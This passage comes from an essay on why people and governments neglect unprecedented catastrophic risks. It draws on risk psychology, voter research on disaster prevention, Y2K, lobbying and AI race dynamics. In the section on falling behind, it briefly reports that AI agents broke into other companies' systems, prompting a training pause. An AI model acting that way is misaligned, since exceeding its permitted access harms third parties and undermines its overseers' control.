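| 10% chance of 32 | Sure gain of 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

In every problem, the rare outcome had less influence on the students who sampled than on those who read a description. In the first, for example, the 20% chance of getting nothing put off far more of the students who had read about it. The groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, and only the result in the second problem could easily have been due to chance. Psychologists call the difference between the groups the description-experience gap.

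Much of it arose because students stopped sampling early. The median was 15 presses per problem, or about seven for each button. Someone who samples an option seven times, with a 10% chance of a large loss each time, has a 48% chance (0.9 to the power of 7) of never seeing the loss. Longer samples can mislead too. If 1,000 people each sample that option 20 times, about 392 will see the loss fewer than the expected two times, and about 323 will see it more than twice. Across the experiment, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied.

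The students' choices reflected the outcomes they had seen. In the problem with the sure loss of 3 and the possible loss of 32, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the large loss less often than expected. All 12 gambled, compared with six of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent draws. The second half of their draws predicted 75% of their choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. This also leads people to give rare events less weight, because those events are unlikely to be among the last few outcomes they saw.

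Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, objected that the effect was mostly statistical. A student who has pressed a button seven times and seen only zeros has no reason to suspect a large loss, so it is odd to say the student gives it too little weight. Fox and Hadar reanalysed the data using prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between gambles, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. When they used the true odds, the theory correctly predicted only 27% of choices after sampling. It predicted 69% when they used the frequencies each student had seen, slightly more than the 63% for students who had read the odds.

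Later experimenters found that sampling error was only part of the explanation. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, first adjusted the payoffs so that each of 121 students was roughly indifferent between a likely small prize and an unlikely large one. Some students then drew every ball from two boxes of 100, using pencil and paper to keep a tally, so they saw the rare prize exactly as often as the odds implied. They still chose the unlikely prize only 38% of the time, compared with 56% for students who read the odds.

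*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), the largest review, covered more than 6,000 participants and 70,000 choices. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points, far below the 36 points originally found, although it was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing. The largest cause was that people sampled few outcomes before choosing. When they were free to decide when to stop sampling, they stopped before seeing every possible outcome in about a third of cases. But some gap remained even when the frequencies people saw closely matched the true odds.

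Fox and Hadar were therefore right about most, but not all, of the effect. The experiments used small stakes and mostly odds of a few per cent or more, so nobody can use them to calculate how people weigh a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe.

### When the event has never happened

When a risk is unprecedented, everyone is like the student who never drew the large loss. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, tested how such people choose. They had 111 students draw ten times from each button. When choosing between the buttons, some students saw labels listing only the outcomes they had drawn, while others saw labels listing every possible outcome but not its probability.

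Students who never drew the loss of 32 were much more likely to take the sure loss of 3 if the label mentioned the larger loss. Of the 26 who saw it on the label, 14 took the sure loss, compared with one of the 16 who saw no mention of it. Among students who had drawn the large loss, about 70% took the sure loss. A bare statement that the loss was possible therefore had much of the same effect as drawing it.

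This is encouraging for people who warn of unprecedented dangers, but the students had no reason to doubt the label. Officials often hear such warnings from people whose motives or competence they question, while other experts insist the outcome is impossible.

Hertwig and Wulff also report that people give a warning more weight if they receive it before starting an activity than after a run of safe experiences. Despite dire warnings from volcanologists and offers of cash to move, nearly 800,000 people live in the most exposed zone around Mount Vesuvius, which last erupted in 1944. For someone who has lived there for 20 years without an eruption, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another quiet day tomorrow at over 99.9%. This estimate is reasonable, but it is a poor guide to whether to raise a family there.

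Sometimes people have neither experience of a danger nor a usable description of it. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that researchers in Wuhan may have been in this position when the first reports of Covid-19 emerged. They acknowledge that research on the gap between description and experience does not address such cases. Without either, people have to reason from what seems similar, and their judgment of a new virus depends heavily on whether they compare it to a common cold or to MERS.

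### Why some new dangers cause alarm

People can worry about dangers they have never seen, as many did about nuclear power in the 1970s. In a study published in 1979 but conducted before the accident at Three Mile Island, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while risk experts ranked it twentieth. The League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but many of them expected an enormous number of deaths in a disastrous year.

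Slovic and his colleagues later asked people to rate hazards on many qualities, and found that most of the ratings reflected two underlying factors, dread and the unknown. A hazard scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic, fatal and unfair in how it divides risks and benefits. It scores high on the unknown factor if it seems new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show its effects. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

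The experts' rankings mostly followed the number of deaths expected each year. This is sensible for hazards with long records, such as cars, but an expert who judged by past deaths alone would miss an unprecedented risk. Members of the public who worry about what could happen in an exceptional year are right to consider that possibility, even if their estimates of the risk are wrong.

Dread can also make people indifferent to probability, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser call probability neglect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 2001 by asking people how much they would pay to avoid a $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 if the chance of the penalty was 1% and $18 if it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the medians were $7 and $10, a small difference given that the shock was 99 times more likely in the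 second case.

One explanation is that people judge an action by imagining a few of its possible outcomes, and extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their odds justify. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops this idea into a mathematical model, which also accounts for several other known biases in memory and choice. If the model is right, people may go from never thinking about a catastrophe to thinking about it too much once they can imagine it.

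Alarm also spreads from person to person. According to Kuran and Sunstein (2007), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, an article first published in 1999, this usually starts when a striking event leads some people to say publicly that a danger is serious. People who know little about the danger reasonably take those statements as evidence, while others have doubts but keep quiet or join in because they want approval. The more people talk about the danger, the more easily it comes to mind and the more likely it seems, so more people speak up. Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately try to start this process "availability entrepreneurs", and they may be activists, companies or officials.

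Kuran and Sunstein give the example of Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television programme linked it to cancer in children, apple sales fell sharply, and the manufacturer withdrew it from use on food. Kuran and Sunstein regard this as a mass scare about a minor risk. To prevent such mistakes, they want to give civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and the public easy access to a scientific database on risks. But they also credit public campaigns about risks with getting people to act on real problems they had ignored for years.

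Their proposals are harder to apply to unprecedented risks, for which a database would have few entries. Social pressure can also suppress concern about a danger. If most people in a profession treat a danger as science fiction, those who privately worry about it have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence makes the danger seem less credible to everyone else.

### When people ignore a new danger and when they fear it

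These findings conflict less than they seem to. Slovic's respondents reacted to a printed list of hazards, which drew their attention to each one, much as Hadar and Fox's labels did. People can ignore a danger because they have never heard of it, as they did with CFCs before 1974, and then find it frightening once someone describes it.

How people react to a danger they have heard of depends heavily on whether it is familiar and whether they chose it. Medical X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked X-rays only 22nd out of 30 hazards, while experts ranked them seventh. People choose to have an X-ray, they benefit from it directly, and most have had one without noticing any harm. Someone else usually decides to build a nuclear power station, and few people have any experience of what goes on inside it.

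The evidence suggests that people tend to neglect a danger they have not experienced if nobody has described it to them or if they have long lived with it unharmed. They tend to fear it if they hear a vivid description before they get used to it, particularly if other people would be imposing it on them. This is an inference, because none of these studies varied all of those conditions together.

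In a second experiment, Barron and Ursino had people choose repeatedly between options and then estimate how often the rare outcome had occurred. The participants overestimated its frequency, even though they had chosen as if it hardly mattered. Someone may therefore tell a pollster that a disaster is quite likely and still do nothing to prepare for it.

### Who worries more about AI

Opinion surveys on AI seem to contradict Wiener's prediction that experts would worry more than the public about rare catastrophic risks. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, separately, a group of AI experts. 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next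 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts (*AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows*, 2025).

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows similar divisions over jobs and medical care. It found that 73% of experts were positive about AI's effect on jobs, compared with 23% of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%.

These questions are a poor test of Wiener's prediction, because most of them concern familiar kinds of harm. The AI company Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that their most common fears were losing jobs to AI (64%) and becoming mentally dependent on it (56%). People have seen machines replace workers before, so they can easily think of examples.

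Poll results also depend on which experts are asked. People who build AI for a living are more likely than most to think it is worth building. Their lower concern might come from better knowledge, a financial interest or their long use of AI without harm, and the polls cannot separate these explanations. People who study catastrophic risks could give different answers.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5%. In a YouGov poll in mid-2025, about four in ten Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race. These results don't show which group is more worried, because the researchers estimated a probability while the Americans rated their concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard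 University* (2026) notes that researchers have done comparatively little work on how lay people assess this risk or change their minds about it.

Even so, the public has not overlooked the idea of losing control of AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the surveys in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. She said that fear that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable was one of the main reasons for public apprehension, and that the gap between the public and AI insiders was like "night and day".

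Wiener's prediction therefore looks wrong for AI in general and remains largely untested for AI catastrophe. He assumed people would have nothing to bring to mind, but with AI they have decades of films, public warnings and a product many of them use every day. Just imagining an event can make it seem more likely. His prediction may be more accurate for supervolcanoes, which get much less attention.

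### Numbing to large numbers

Wiener's second cause of neglect is mass numbing, the tendency to value each life less as more lives are at risk. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and two colleagues asked people how many lives a medical programme would have to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. These answers imply a value of about $1,100 for each life saved in the first case and $100 in the second.

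People may have judged the programme partly by the share of victims it saved, which is not quite the same as feeling less sympathy for each victim. A better-known experiment tested sympathy directly. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 for completing a survey and then invited them to donate some of it to charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

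That result has not held up well. When Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 Americans online, they found no sign that people gave more to an identified victim. An earlier review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley had found only a very small average effect. It would therefore be unwise to rely on Quist's stronger claim that people feel more for one victim than for a group, or to assume that a warning about human extinction will work better if it features one child.

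There is better evidence that people's concern grows much more slowly than the number at risk. They may also see little difference between a very large disaster and the end of humanity. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst, but fewer than a quarter of the Americans in the main comparison group thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from nothing to 80%. When the researchers told people to assume that humanity would otherwise have an extremely good future, about three-quarters thought the step to 100% was worse.

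This is not necessarily a bias, because someone who cares mainly about people alive today can reasonably think that the first 80% of deaths matter more than the last 20%. But the result suggests that people don't usually think about lost future generations unless someone prompts them to.

### Whether politicians judge any better

In 2018, Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to serving legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The legislators were at least as prone to the usual errors, even though politicians make risky decisions for a living and receive briefings that most voters never see.

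Researchers asked legislators to choose between a certain result and a gamble in response to a deadly disease. In the classic version of this problem, 600 people are at risk, and most people prefer a programme that saves 200 of them for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the same programme is described as one in which 400 people will certainly die, most people choose the gamble. The wording strongly affected the legislators' choices too. They were also more inclined than citizens to continue with a failing project after investing in it, and to favour whichever option the researchers described as existing policy.

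This preference for existing policy matters most for risks that have never occurred, because the existing policy on them is often to do nothing. A minister with this bias would need unusually strong evidence to act.

Sjoerd Stolwijk and Barbara Vis (2021) tested 211 local politicians in the Netherlands for two other errors. One was scope neglect, or giving too little weight to how many people or things a problem affects. The other was judging a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it, such as thinking an earthquake that causes a flood is more likely than a flood. The politicians made both errors. The second could mislead anyone reading about an imagined disaster, because plausible details can make the disaster more convincing even though they make it less probable.

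None of this research examined how politicians judge a danger without precedent, or practical pressures such as whether voters would support prevention. But it gives reason to doubt that politicians will correct the public's mistakes about risk, and their advisers may not do so either. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri (2019) found similar biases among staff at the World Bank and the British government's development department, although discussing the problems with colleagues appeared to reduce some of these biases.

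## What officials gain and lose by preventing a disaster

Even an official who judges a danger correctly may have little to gain by acting on it. Prevention costs money or restricts somebody now, and the people affected know whom to blame. The benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen, and often it would have happened long after the official left office.

Suppose a mayor can spend $100 million on a flood barrier that will last 50 years. Without it, the city has a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $1 billion of damage. The barrier saves an average of $10 million a year, or $500 million over its life, so it is a good investment for the city. But a mayor who serves four years and counts only the savings in that time would weigh an average benefit of $40 million against the $100 million cost. There is a 96% chance that no such flood will happen before the mayor leaves.

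A mayor who builds a flood barrier can point to it, and people will see it hold back the water when a flood comes. An official who prevents an accident with a new technology has no such visible proof, and critics can say that no accident would have happened anyway. If the official does nothing and an accident follows, it is uncertain who will be blamed, because experts disagreed and earlier governments did nothing either. But an official who bans a product can expect its maker to complain immediately and to name the official responsible.

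### Why the threat of punishment is weak

Companies take care partly because victims can sue them, and officials take care partly because voters can remove them. Such threats could in principle make up for the lack of reward, but they lose their force when a disaster is large enough. Wiener called this underdeterrence and named it as the third cause of neglect.

A company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it couldn't fully compensate an accident's victims, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that such firms take too little care. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $100 million, so it has a financial reason to spend at most $100 million on removing the risk, a hundredth of what that would be worth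 to society. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap, but the same paper treats about $20 billion as the amount of damage insurers could feasibly cover.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that no lawsuit is possible after human extinction. He proposes that courts award extra damages after a smaller accident if the company responsible had also risked a disaster too large to insure. The company would then pay while it still had money and a court could still make it pay, but this works only if a smaller accident happens before the disaster.

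Officials face a similar limit. A minister can lose office only once, whether a disaster kills a hundred people or a hundred million, and if it destroys the government there will be no election or inquiry. Ministers would suffer with everyone else, so they have the same strong personal reason as any citizen to want the disaster prevented, but that doesn't make their careers depend on preventing it. Underdeterrence matters much less for disasters after which courts and elections still function, which are most of the disasters officials deal with.

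### What voters have rewarded

Voters could still give officials a reason to prevent disasters by rewarding prevention at elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether Americans do this, using the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly every U.S. county, they combined election results with estimates of natural disaster damage and records of federal spending. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning.

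Counties differ in many ways that affect both spending and votes, so Healy and Malhotra looked at how each county changed over time, and allowed for national swings in each election. In simplified form, their equation was:

vote share = county effect + year effect + a × damage + b × relief + c × preparedness + d × previous vote share

Here "vote share" means the share won by the president's party, and the spending figures are logarithms of the amount spent per person over three years. The reward for relief is measured by b, and the reward for preparedness by c.

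Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.8 percentage points in a county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. The margin of error allows for a reward at most about a sixth as large as the one for relief. The federal government also spent far more on relief than on preparedness, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

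Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward preparedness projects even when one administration had both started and finished them, which suggests that the reason was not simply uncertainty about which president deserved the credit. Voters did not reward larger projects either. The form of the spending mattered more. Relief won votes when it went directly to individuals, but not when it paid for communal work such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparedness spending is communal, and the 0.4% that went to individuals was too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending of that kind.

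Healy and Malhotra also estimated how much damage preparedness prevents. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Nationally, that meant $49.4 million less damage for $6.7 million of spending, or about $7.37 for each dollar. Because the protection lasts beyond one cycle, they put the total value of a dollar of preparedness at about $15, assuming that the protection depreciates by 6% a year and discounting future savings by 4% a year.

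The $15 figure is uncertain, though other writers often repeat it as if it were exact. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone gives a range of about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average for projects the government chose to fund. If the government funded the most useful ones first, as Healy and Malhotra think likely, the next dollar would prevent less damage than the average one did. Even $3 saved per dollar would be a good return, but voters did not reward the spending.

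### What voters say they want

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, replied that election results cannot show this, because voters may want prevention and still not reward officials for it. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% said the government should prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% said the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention. The preference was still strong in 2023, when Covid-19 was less prominent.

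Respondents also rated imaginary governors who were running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused to do so. Spending more on prevention increased the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for spending more on relief.

Survey answers may not match how people vote, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preventing or preparing for natural disasters. State legislatures put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and nine (82%) passed, compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put to voters at general elections. At that average rate, about eight of the 11 would have passed, so the result doesn't show that prevention is especially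 popular, but it does suggest that voters have no particular objection to paying for it.

One of the measures was Proposition 1E, a $4.1 billion flood-control plan that Californians approved in 2006 with 64% of the vote. In the last poll, about 60% of those with an opinion had supported it, and Gilens and colleagues take the similar figures as a sign that people vote as they say they will. Healy and Malhotra use the same vote to show how hard it is to start prevention. Experts had warned about California's levees for some time, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans.

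Researchers also disagree about how to interpret a survey of 2,618 Americans. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked people to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly below half, and they spend much of the article on why the public might oppose long-term investment. But they also report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness from 1985 to 2010, so preparedness got roughly 3% of the total. Gilens and colleagues therefore treat the 48% as evidence of mass support. That seems the better reading, because matching the median respondent's split would require the government to greatly increase the share it spends on preparedness.

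A more recent experiment, reported in *Prevention or relief?* (2026), also found that people supported prevention at least as much as relief. Participants read about a fictional community facing a flood and rated a policy to help it. They preferred prevention when the residents had been uncooperative with the government.

Officials may underestimate how much voters care about preparedness. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, but the legislators said they responded less to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on the study, adds that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief and expect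 relief spending to help them win re-election.

### Why popular prevention wins few votes

Prevention can be popular and still win few votes, because voters can only reward spending they know about. Suppose the effects in the survey of imaginary governors applied to a real election. Relief spending would gain a governor 1.5 points if every voter heard about it. Prevention spending would gain about 1 point if only one voter in ten heard about it, even though it was far more popular with those who knew. Relief follows an event that is already in the news, and people who receive a cheque know they received it, but a stronger levee gets little coverage unless it fails.

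Legislators can make this worse if they wrongly believe that voters don't care about prevention. They then have no reason to publicise it, so voters don't hear about it or reward it, and the next election seems to confirm the legislators' belief.

Some evidence suggests that publicity helps officials win votes for disaster preparation. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The Democrats, who held the presidency, gained 1.9 points more in Project Impact counties than in other counties between 1996 and 2000. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage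 the programme was credited with limiting.

Lack of information is probably only part of the explanation. Someone can sincerely prefer prevention and still choose candidates based on the economy or abortion. A survey that describes a governor only by disaster spending leaves out most of what people usually vote on. Gilens and colleagues also suggest that officials listen more to small, vocal groups than to the public as a whole, and people who have just lost their homes have good reason to be vocal.

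In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials who assume voters won't reward prevention are wrong. This is too confident, because his respondents would have rewarded governors for prevention the survey had just told them about, while a real governor would first have to get voters to notice it.

### Dangers with no past cases

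These findings apply only partly to dangers that have never occurred. The most encouraging result is that people who had lived through a disaster were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else, whether Bechtel and Mannino measured experience by asking respondents or by using records of local damage. If support doesn't depend on personal experience, people might also support preparing for something nobody has experienced.

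But everyone in these surveys already knew that floods and epidemics happen. Bechtel and Mannino told some respondents that better preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those respondents allocated an average of about $50 million to preparedness, compared with $44 million among people who had not been told. Anderson and colleagues also found that information about past losses could build support, which spares officials from making difficult predictions. Someone who wants protection against an unprecedented danger has no past losses to cite and must use predictions to persuade people.

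The surveys also left out two points that people usually argue about. No expert told respondents that the disaster was impossible, and nobody told them that preventing it might mean giving up a useful product. There is also little point in asking whether people prefer prevention or relief when a catastrophe would leave no survivors to help. Preventing that kind of catastrophe has to compete instead with schools, hospitals and tax cuts, which all have visible beneficiaries.

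### The year 2000 problem

An official who prevents an unprecedented disaster may later look foolish, because when prevention works, no disaster happens and the effort seems unnecessary. This is called the preparedness paradox, and a common example is the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K.

To save memory, many early programmers stored years as two digits, so that 1999 was 99. After midnight on 31 December 1999, their programs might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate or crash. Nobody had seen this happen across a whole economy, but a few programs failed early. In 1997 a Michigan greengrocer sued the suppliers of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

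Companies and governments spent years finding and correcting the faulty dates. Gartner, a research firm, estimated that the work would cost between $300 billion and $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put the American cost at about $100 billion, and the federal government itself spent roughly $8.5 billion.

When the date arrived, banks, airlines and power stations kept working. There were some failures. The Pentagon temporarily could not process data from some of its spy satellites, and a computer error at a hospital in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the failures were much smaller than many people had feared, and people soon began to argue over whether the spending had been necessary.

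A special committee of the US Senate called its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. The Australian economist John Quiggin disagreed, arguing in 2005 that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. His best evidence was that organisations and countries that had done much less also had few serious problems. Italy and Russia, for example, had both started late. The US State Department was worried enough about Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova to let non-essential embassy staff leave before the new year, but none of those countries had a disaster.

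Defenders of the spending reply that Russia depended less on computers than the United States did. Countries that started late could also use software that manufacturers had already corrected and methods that others had tested, so they may have been safe partly because other countries had spent the money.

Both sides can be partly right. Large banks had old programs that calculated with dates all day, and engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see it fail, so at least some of the repairs were probably necessary. The experience of the late starters suggests that much of the later spending, on less important systems, achieved very little. Estimates of the value of flood defences leave a similar question open, since a high average return is only weak evidence that the last dollar was well spent.

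The preparedness paradox can also excuse waste, because anyone who spends heavily on protection against an imaginary danger can point to the absence of a disaster as proof of success. To tell whether prevention worked, people need a comparison, such as a test on an unrepaired computer or a similar country that did less. When a danger threatens the whole world at once, there may be no other country to use as a comparison.

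Officials therefore also have to consider how a false alarm would affect their credibility. According to Wiener's 2005 review, Posner worried that false alarms make the public stop paying attention, while the biologist Jared Diamond argued that a warning system sensitive enough to catch real dangers will inevitably give some false alarms. Diamond is right about warning systems, but an official who raises a false alarm may lose their job.

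Officials had unusual incentives to fix the Y2K bug, which helps explain why governments acted. The deadline was fixed and close, so many officials could expect to still be in office when it came and to be blamed for any failure. The repairs threatened no major industry and made a lot of money for consultants and software firms. An official worried about humans losing control of AI has no such deadline, and the companies involved have much more to lose from precautions.

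### Pressure from industry

The costs of restricting a technology often fall on a few companies, while the benefits are spread across the whole population. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why this gives companies an advantage. Each company has enough at stake to pay for lobbyists. A citizen gains too little from any one rule to do the same, and benefits from it even if other people do the lobbying.

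In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. Polls published by the bill's supporters showed large majorities in favour, although opponents objected to the wording of the questions. Nobody can tell how much the lobbying affected Newsom's decision, because some academics also opposed the bill and Newsom gave reasons that had nothing to do with company profits. But the veto fits the flood surveys, which suggest that broad support is not enough if few people will change their vote over the issue.

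The industry has since applied pressure more directly. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Even if such a campaign fails, other legislators learn that sponsoring a bill may bring them a well-funded opponent, while leaving it to someone else carries no comparable risk.

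Slowing AI may hurt officials politically more than Olson's theory suggests, because the losses would spread beyond the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that roughly a third of Americans' wealth was in the same shares. If a restriction made those shares fall, millions of voters would see the loss in their pension accounts within days.

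### The fear of falling behind

A company asked to hold back can answer that a competitor will go ahead anyway. In Pacing the Frontier, a petition for an international means of slowing AI development, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies acknowledged that competition was too intense for any one company to slow down alone. Governments can make the same argument about each other. According to Axios, American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China.

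If an official restricts AI and China then takes the lead, everyone will see it and rivals will blame the official. Few people will ask how great the danger was if the official instead allows a dangerous race and the country is lucky enough to avoid disaster.

Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose a company scores 4 if it races while its rival slows down, 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, and 1 if it slows down alone. Racing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and score 2, when they could have scored 3. Promising to slow down would not help unless someone enforced the agreement, because each company would gain by breaking it.

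But the comparison may be wrong if racing could cause a catastrophe that also destroys the winner. Racing against a rival that has slowed down might then be worth 2 instead of 4. Each side would prefer to slow down if it was confident that the other would too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The two sides would still need a way to check on each other, but they would have much less reason to cheat.

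Whether governments compete or cooperate on AI depends partly on how dangerous they think it is. A government that considers loss of control very unlikely will see a race worth winning, while one that takes the danger seriously has more reason to seek an agreement. Disagreement about how likely loss of control is also makes cooperation harder, because each government has to guess how worried the others are.

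Some forms of restraint are also possible without losing the lead, which people who make this argument tend to overlook. OpenAI paused its own training after its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so a leading company can pause at least briefly, although in this case it took an accident. China has required many public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, but those rules are largely about controlling political content and don't show that China would accept limits on its most capable models. The fear of falling behind is a serious objection to a long halt by one country alone, but a weak objection to rules that require companies to report accidents or that protect employees who raise concerns, because these would hardly slow anyone down.

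## How accidents and near misses lead to law

An accident can change what officials gain and lose by acting. Once people have seen a danger, they ask who allowed it, and a politician who does nothing has to defend that choice. In September 2026, during a debate over AI, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

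Many accidents and near misses lead to no new law. Political scientists have studied why some accidents lead to legislation within months while others fade from the news.

### From an event to a vote

In the late 1970s the American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about how issues reach the top of the agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem for government to solve, perhaps because of an accident or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often years before any politician wants one, and drop any that look unworkable or too expensive. The politics stream consists of elections, changes in the public mood and campaigns by interest groups.

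A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Somebody usually has to bring them together. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs, and noticed that many had a favourite solution long before they found a problem to attach it to. The window closes when people lose interest, the officials in charge change, or people feel they have dealt with the problem, even if they haven't.

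Another political scientist, Thomas Birkland, studied the events that open these windows. His *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The timing matters because it gives agencies and companies no chance to settle on a reassuring account before the public hears the news. People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for a focusing event that does little damage but makes something worse seem possible.

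The Exxon Valdez oil spill, one of Birkland's cases, illustrates the whole process from accident to law. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil, and pictures of dying seabirds soon appeared widely on television. Congress had been arguing about who should pay for oil spills since the 1970s, so members already had bills to work from. In August 1990 they passed the Oil Pollution Act, which made shipping companies liable for more of the damage and required new tankers to have double hulls.

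That sequence can stop at any point. Sometimes an event gets no attention, especially if it was a near miss. In a 2008 study, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but people were much harsher when the mission failed than when luck alone had saved it. Even if an engineer sees a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, the engineer's boss may see it as evidence that the system worked.

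Disasters sometimes draw plenty of attention when no one has a proposal ready. Birkland found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss how to reduce future damage, because seismologists and engineers had organised and were ready with ideas. No comparable group existed for hurricanes in the period he studied, and after hurricanes members of Congress talked mostly about relief.

Sometimes a ready proposal fails because too few legislators support it. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, the Senate voted on a plan to extend background checks on gun buyers. Polls put public support at around 90%, but the plan got 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.

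### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power allows a closer comparison, because three serious accidents involved the same technology and led to very different international responses.

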